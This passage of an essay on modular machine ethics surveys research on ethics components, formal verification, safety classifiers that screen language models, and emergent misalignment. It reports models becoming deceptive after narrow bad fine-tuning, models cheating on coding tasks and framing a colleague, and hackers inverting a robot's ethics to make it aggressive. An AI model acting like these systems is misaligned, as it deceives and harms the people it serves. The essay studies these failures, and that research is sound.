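- With the human's score, the robot was helpful. It pointed to the correct button when the human approached the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing.
- With its own score, the robot was competitive. It went to the correct button itself, even when this blocked the human.
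- With the human's score multiplied by −1, the robot was aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button when the human approached the correct one, and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake.

If engineers can separate a value function from the rest of a robot, somebody can also replace it. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, owners who choose bad settings and, above all, hackers who might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had advocated ethical robots in an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, provided that legislation backed them up.

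The result does not clearly count against modularity. All three robots had the same modular design, so the experiment cannot show that a robot with its ethics spread throughout the controller would be harder to corrupt. Part of the argument also applies to any capable machine, whatever its design, because a robot that understands people well enough to help them could use the same understanding to harm them.

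The claim that a small set of rules gives an attacker an easy target does concern explicit ethics. But to avoid pedestrians, a driverless car without explicit ethics still has to predict where they will walk, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Separating the ethics component mostly changes how much work the attacker has to do. It also makes defence easier, because comparing one short file with an approved copy takes a manufacturer far less work than searching a whole controller for altered behaviour. The experiment is therefore a good reason to protect the evaluation function, but a weak reason to merge it with the rest of the system.

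Designers must also decide what happens when the check fails. In the 2018 version, a robot that cannot authenticate its ethical rules carries on without them, whereas in the 2016 version it shuts down. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes a middle option, in which ethics modules work like device drivers. A robot without a valid module for traffic rules, for instance, could not drive, but its other functions would still work. This seems the best of the three for most machines, although a car that loses its module on a motorway would still need a safe way to stop.

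### Where the component should sit

*Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) compares two positions for an ethics component. A component in front of the decision-making examines every potential action and passes on only the permissible ones, which takes a lot of computing. If the component sits beside the decision-making, it only approves or rejects actions the system suggests. This takes less computing, but somebody could remove the component and leave a system that still works.

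In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that every robot's operating system should contain an "ethical substrate" separating the sensors and motors from all higher-level software, so that the ethical controls can't be removed. In one of their stories, terrorists steal a military robot and discard its ethical controls, which sit above the operating system. In another, a hospital company adds an empathy module to a robot that cares for dying patients. After meeting a patient who is worried about leaving his daughter destitute, the robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher in a similar position and starts making methamphetamine.

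They turn the second story into a small proof. Each module comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, together with what it knows. The facts are as follows:

- The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
- The robot's general knowledge includes the facts that meeting this need means giving money, that giving money requires having it, that the only ways to get it are selling drugs or some legal activity, and that selling drugs is illegal.
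- The designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Checking each module separately finds no problem. But when a standard theorem prover is given all the information together, it finds a contradiction, because the robot is both required to sell drugs and forbidden to sell them.

The car sale went wrong in a similar way, since no component did anything objectionable by itself. But the proof only supports pooling the information, and a component outside the operating system could run the same check if it had access to every module. Placing the check in the operating system does have the advantage that newly installed software cannot bypass it. It offers less protection against theft, because although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stipulate that the thieves could not re-engineer the robot, people who have the robot could presumably install another operating system.

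Their requirement is also hard to meet. At the time, their prototype used its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, and they acknowledged that this did not meet the requirement. The check also needs a logical description of what each module knows and requires, which a large neural network does not have by default.

### What formal verification can prove

A small separate component has an advantage that a check spread across a whole robot lacks: engineers can sometimes prove things about it. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. One method, model checking, examines every possible run of a program, which is practical only if there are not too many of them. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took some of their inspiration from verified operating-system kernels, so a component could in principle be both small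 and deeply embedded.)

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a consequence engine, a forerunner of the Ethical Layer. In earlier physical tests, a small wheeled robot with such an engine had tried to stop other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. It always succeeded when there was one stand-in, but when there were two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

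The team rebuilt the scenario on a simulated five-by-five grid. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. One of the two humans fell in with a probability of about 0.72.

They then examined the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. The model checker covered all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible cases. The proof shows that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It does not show that the predictions are correct. Dennis and colleagues note that the system is only as good as its simulator, and that somebody else has to decide the ethical priorities.

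Paul Bremner and colleagues obtained a similar result for a governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) reports that the model checker tried every way of ranking two or three tasks under the laws. It found, for example, that the governor selected a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher point out that this shows the governor follows the laws, but not that the laws match the values of the people the robot affects.

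In one example, a smart home that followed the principle of double effect would not evacuate people during a fire at night. Having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored +10. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so evacuation scored +9 in total and was clearly worthwhile. But the principle forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one, and having the lights on counted as bad, so the system ruled out the evacuation.

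The program had applied its rule correctly, and the description of the house looked sensible enough that many people would have approved it. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. Such checks work only for requirements that someone has written down. Vanderelst and Winfield hoped that verification would catch failures like the one with two humans, but a model checker would have caught that failure only if someone had first specified whom the robot should save.

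### Classifiers that screen language models

Developers of language models now use similar components. A classifier, or guard model, is a separate trained model that checks users' messages or the main model's output and blocks text that breaks certain rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed figures for two generations of its "constitutional classifiers". The constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals.

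*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which judged inputs and outputs separately. To estimate the cost on real traffic, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from Claude's users and counted how much text each classifier would have to process. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, compares that system with its successor:

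| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points higher than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Additional computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack figures come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable, but the second generation requires much less added computation and makes far fewer false refusals. It would wrongly block about 500 of every million harmless queries, compared with about 3,800 for the first generation.

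Much of the improvement in security came from giving the classifier more context. The older system could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent by itself, for much the same reason that Ana's checker approved her advertisement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. According to Anthropic, this cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but needed 50 per cent more computing.

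*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that reduces computation by screening every exchange with a simple first check and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The first check can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. The paper reports that the final system uses one-fortieth as much computation as the classifier that reads every exchange in full.

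The rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over a month of ordinary traffic for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate for specialists may be very different. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A refusal can come from the model's own training as well as from a separate classifier, so these are not error rates for classifiers. But they suggest that an average over all users is a poor guide to how often a biologist will meet a refusal.

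The evidence for these classifiers also differs from a formal proof. A model checker could cover all 65,536 cases for the consequence engine, but nobody can list every conversation a language model might have. Anthropic relies instead on sampling and on more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system. Nobody found an attack that worked across all the test questions, which is good evidence that the kinds of attack people tried don't work that broadly, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

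The second generation is also less separate than the first. Its first check is a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the main model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text). Anthropic found that the probe and the external classifier each caught things that the other missed. Developers can't simply move a probe trained on one model's activations to a different model, so they lose some of the portability that Vanderelst and Winfield wanted from a separate layer. But the probe can use information that may never appear in the output. A probe on Ana's planning component could in principle detect that the component had processed the information about the gearbox and left it out, if developers first trained the probe to recognise omissions.

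## Whether values can be separated from other abilities in a language model

Developers train a language model as a whole. The model in Ana's planning component uses the same weights to draft the advertisement and estimate the price, and those weights also determine how honest the text is. Unlike Vanderelst and Winfield, who designed a separate Ethical Layer, the model's developers don't design a separate part for its values, but training might still have produced one.

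Two kinds of experiment help to show whether a model's values can be separated from its other abilities. The first makes a small change inside the model. If this alters its moral behaviour but leaves its knowledge and skill intact, its values are to that extent separable from its abilities. The second trains the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. If its behaviour also changes in unrelated areas, its values are linked to one another. A model's values could be linked in this way and still be separable from its abilities, so a good experiment measures competence as well as behaviour.

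### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its content.

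The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers did not make it misaligned, so further training alone does not explain the effect.

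Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. Because a reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, they suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured conduct and ability separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

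Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model shows the behaviour in every answer counted. For instance, a rise from 60 to 77 per cent gives a shift of 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. Ability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
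|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

In most of the models trained on bad answers, bad behaviour spread across subjects while ability barely changed. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that a model's values are linked to one another, and some evidence that they can change without its abilities changing too. The separation is imperfect, because the share of coherent answers also fell, by 11 percentage points for Llama.

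A model's values also shift somewhat independently of one another. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

### How robust the effect is

The two newest models in the table shifted least, but this may not mean that newer models resist bad training. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In Qwen3.8-27B, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which might explain why it shifted less. Gemma-4-31B still shifted considerably on deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

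Other replications give mixed results. When Nadaf repeated the comparison of insecure and educational code on a model with 14 billion parameters, the versions trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent). *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause the effect, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did.

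Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials on one test. In another set-up, the largest model became less misaligned.

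Recovery may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

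All this makes it hard to predict how far the effects of bad training will spread in a particular model. But the spread has appeared in many models and in well-controlled experiments, so developers can't assume that training a model on a narrow task will change only its behavior on that task.

### Personas and other explanations

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during its original training. Later training on reckless advice strengthens whatever in the model represents a reckless or malicious speaker, since this makes the bad answers more likely. That speaker's other bad traits then appear in unrelated conversations.

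Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

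Fine-tuning a model on bad advice also weakens features associated with being helpful. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), restoring one such feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the fine-tuned models, with incoherent answers also below 1 per cent.

Nadaf found a set of directions linked to recklessness in a model before fine-tuning it on bad data. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This supports the idea that the model already represents recklessness before fine-tuning. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate learning that behaviour from generalising it into broader misalignment.

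*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects explanations that treat models like people and argues for studying the effect as ordinary generalisation from data. The disagreement is partly about words, because a "persona" in these experiments is a pattern of activation that researchers named after the text that triggers it. A single evil character is also too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce more factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

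### Directions for characters and moral concerns

A model's activations at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. Researchers typically find a direction by comparing the average activations for two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers. They then test whether the direction affects the model's output by adding it to the activations or removing it.

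In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main difference between the roles, which gives the axis its name, was how closely each resembled the model's default assistant character. Some conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move the models away from this default, sometimes with harmful results. Keeping the models' activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful answers without reducing ability, which is the kind of local change that would show that values can be separated from other abilities.

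In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made another local change. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on bad advice, one each for medicine, finance and extreme sports, and looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) most associated with misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for finance, from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for sports and from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medicine. Coherence did not fall. The test used only nine questions. Some misalignment remained, so other parts of the model also contributed.

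*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found a distinct direction for each of the five kinds of moral concern in Haidt and Joseph's theory. Adding one of these directions changed the model's moral answers in predictable ways. The researchers chose the five categories in advance, so the result does not show that the models would divide morality the same way by themselves. Yu and colleagues describe the underlying mechanisms as only "partly disentangled".

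Refusing harmful requests also has its own direction, which *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) distinguishes from the directions for a model's persona and for its assistant character. A model's tendency to refuse is therefore a poor measure of its values as a whole.

### A small control with wide effects

A trait can have a compact internal representation and still affect everything the model does. Adding the trait's direction *v* with strength α changes the activations *h* to *h* + α*v*. Every later layer works from the changed activations, and the change is repeated for each word the model writes, so one adjustment can affect a car advertisement, medical advice and a poem.

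Lu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The same dimensions accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of all variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations.

Such a direction is not a module in the engineering sense, because nothing limits the information that can affect it. Developers can monitor or adjust it, but they cannot remove it and test it alone. Moving it between models has only limited success. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that transferring a misalignment direction to a model that shared only its original training with the source made about 2.8 per cent of the second model's answers misaligned.

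Suppose a developer trained Ana's assistant on thousands of advertisements that left out known faults, because these fetched better prices. The assistant might also become less honest about the side effects of a medicine. It may be difficult to teach it only to leave faults out of advertisements. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found none that clearly taught the narrow behaviour with less damage elsewhere.

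Good behaviour can also spread from one area to another. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on ethical examples improved safety even in categories the researchers had left out of the training. But Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite evidence in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

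Liu and colleagues trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and measured how the models' adherence to 66 values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). A developer therefore cannot tell from a list of values which ones will change together.

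### Correct verdicts and the reasons behind them

Developers mostly judge a model's values by its answers, but a model can change internally without its answers showing it. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which, after further training on harmless data, misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but remained on prompts that resembled the original bad training data.

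Even a model with no hidden fault can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence matters for predicting a model's behavior, because a model that gets familiar cases right for irrelevant reasons may fail on unfamiliar ones.

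*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three difficulties the team identified. The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Moral multidimensionality means that a good judgement depends on many interacting considerations, including non-moral ones. Pluralism means that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one of its own.

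Suppose Ana asks her assistant whether to tell a buyer about her car's faulty gearbox, and it answers yes. It may have considered the buyer's likely loss, or it may have repeated the standard advice to sellers. A tester cannot tell which from the answer alone, but could change the case so that the buyer is the garage that diagnosed the fault. The standard advice would still be to disclose the fault, but the garage already knows about it and so doesn't need to be told. Changing the colour of the car should make no difference to the answer.

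Many existing tests do little of this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests rely too heavily on prepared scenarios that point out the moral features, and that they concentrate on predicting verdicts. The paper instead assesses five skills: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. Ana's ethics component lacked the last of these skills.

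Scoring these skills on a large scale is difficult because a language model used as the judge needs the ability it is supposed to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. The test gives good evidence of a problem when the model's choices change, but weaker evidence of competence when they don't, because an assistant that overlooked the garage report in every version of the case would pass.

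Interpretability could supply part of the missing evidence. Yu and colleagues' experiments show that internal representations of moral concerns can influence a model's answers, which counts against the view that its moral language is mere imitation. But they do not show which facts in a case led to the verdict. To find out, a tester would have to remove the buyer's likely loss from the case, check that the model's internal representation of harm changed, and then show that this change altered the verdict.

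## Combining the verdicts of several moral components

No test removes all doubt about a single component, so a designer might give Ana's assistant several ethics components and combine their verdicts. However, the combined verdict can be logically inconsistent even when every component is consistent, and components that make the same mistakes add little protection.

### Majorities that contradict each other

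Suppose three components judge Ana's advertisement. They all accept that publishing it is forbidden if and only if it misleads (P) and the buyer relies on it (Q), but they disagree about whether these conditions hold:

| | P: it misleads | Q: the buyer relies on it | Forbidden (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Component 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Component 3 | No | Yes | No |
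| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition for forbidding the advertisement, yet a majority also holds that it is not forbidden. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first described it in rulings by panels of judges. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant broke it, even though only one judge finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

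Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions and always produce a rational set of collective judgements:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
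- Systematicity: the collective judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgements is rational in their sense if it is complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains every proposition under consideration that follows from it). The theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

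The proof for three components is short. In the table, two components accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that the advertisement is not forbidden. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of components accepting a proposition can matter, so the system must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the system accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "forbidden" and "not P", which is also inconsistent because an advertisement is forbidden only if it misleads.

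### What each escape costs

A designer therefore has to give something up. One option is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which gives up systematicity. The system would then forbid Ana's advertisement and could explain why, but it would overrule two of its three components.

Voting on each condition separately can even approve an action that every component would have blocked. Suppose the assistant may publish an advertisement only if it is accurate, mentions every known fault and asks a fair price, and each of three components finds that a different condition fails. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the assistant publishes the advertisement. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Verdicts that no member holds are one reason some philosophers treat certain collectives as group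 agents. Someone also has to decide which propositions count as premises, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

Voting only on the conclusion follows the majority's recommendation, but it may leave the system without a coherent reason for its action. The assistant would publish Ana's advertisement even though most of its components judged the advertisement misleading and most judged that the buyer would rely on it. If the buyer complained, the assistant could not give an explanation consistent with its records.

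The designer could instead let one component decide. This guarantees consistency but gives up anonymity, and every mistake that component makes becomes the system's mistake. List and Pettit mention a milder version in which the authority steps in only when the votes conflict, and others can appeal. A single authority also makes responsibility easier to place. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) cites a proof that, in settings like this, only a dictatorship avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility.

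The designer can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. With *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Here *k* is 3, so more than two-thirds of the components must agree, which for three components means all of them. The system would often reach no verdict, and the designer would have to decide what it does in those cases.

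Voting on premises seems the best default for a system that has to explain its decisions. But the software can also easily calculate the vote on the conclusion, and a conflict between the two results is a good reason to ask Ana before publishing anything.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Now suppose that the components only answer whether an act is acceptable, and that each is right 90 per cent of the time about both good and bad acts. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of three are right is

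0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If the checkers are identical, they are always right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. The designer can also change how many objections it takes to block an act:

| Rule | Bad acts missed | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three independent checkers can block | 0.1% | 27.1% |
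| Two of three independent checkers must object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three independent checkers must object | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three identical checkers, any rule | 10% | 10% |

The best rule depends on how common bad acts are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 advertisements are misleading. If any single component could veto an advertisement, the system would almost never let a misleading one through, but it would block about 257 honest ones. A majority rule would miss one or two misleading advertisements and block about 27 honest ones. The majority rule looks better for used-car advertisements, while a veto makes more sense for acts that could kill someone.

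Real checkers fall between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers accept the same false claim as

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10 per cent, independent checkers share a mistake on 1 per cent of false claims. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 3.3 per cent, and one of 0.36 raises it to 4.2 per cent.

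Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations with one method of reading true-or-false judgements from the activations of 15 open-weight models. The higher figure is for models from the same family and the lower one for models from different families. In their data, choosing different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims, and not at all with another method of reading the activations. The accuracy of the individual checkers mattered more than whether they came from different families.

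### Why copies of a model are not independent

Copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same training data and gaps in it. Random sampling makes their answers vary but doesn't give them different knowledge. As *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) puts it, a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes "regardless of random seed".

A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* voters it is

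*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same small model to questions asking for rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models were also far from independent, with a correlation of 0.591.

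Larger models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against roughly 94 per cent predicted for independent models, and its best member alone scored 71.8 per cent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven.

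Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

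A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single component. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not identify which one. No voting rule can choose a right answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed on the same 5.2 per cent of questions in one mathematics benchmark, although each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

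None of these studies measured moral errors, which would require an agreed list of right answers, but they still make it unwise to assume that such errors are independent. In Ana's case, the three checkers' errors could be perfectly correlated whichever models the designer chose, because all three see only the text of the advertisement and not the garage report. Giving one of them access to her e-mails would help more than adding ten checkers without it.

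### Components that represent rival moral theories

Error rates make sense only if there is a right answer to compare verdicts with. A designer who is unsure which moral theory is correct might instead build each component to represent a different theory, and give it a weight equal to the designer's credence in that theory (how probable the designer thinks the theory is).

Suppose the designer gives 60 per cent credence to a theory that puts loyalty to the seller first and 40 per cent to one that puts honesty first. Each theory scores Ana's options from 0 to 1:

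| Option | Loyalty (60%) | Honesty (40%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 9,000 euros and say nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask 7,000 euros and disclose the fault | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Repair the gearbox before selling | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most probable theory, which in this case means saying nothing. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism would have to follow egoism. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

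The weighted scores do take the stakes into account, and they favour disclosure. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. However, nothing fixes the size of one theory's units relative to another's. If the loyalty scores were three times as large, saying nothing would score 1.80 and disclosure 1.62, so the verdict would change even though each theory's ranking and the relative gaps between its options stayed the same. A theory that assigns enormous stakes could also dominate every decision even if its credence is tiny, a problem known as fanaticism. Designers can rescale the theories so that their scores have equal variance, but Newberry and Ord point out that such methods can conflict with other principles of rational choice.

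Their alternative, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, is a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, expecting each option to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the loyalty delegates would expect a 60 per cent chance of their favourite option and a 40 per cent chance of their worst, which is worth 0.6 on their scale. Disclosure is worth 0.7 to them and 0.9 to the honesty delegates, who would expect only 0.4 without a deal. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on disclosure, and neither has to compare its units with the other's.

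To avoid choosing an unpopular option by lottery, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the option with the most votes wins, and that the delegates do not know this. This works for imaginary delegates, but language models playing the delegates might well recognise the arrangement, and a majority would then have little reason to compromise.

The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A system that takes such choices one at a time may make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Deciding everything at once removes the problem but is too complex in practice. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt,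 2024) develops the idea using formal bargaining theory, which at least replaces the imagined negotiations with a definite rule. For an engineer, the parliament is currently more useful as a way to look for compromises than as a procedure to run unsupervised.

### Groups of models that discuss moral dilemmas

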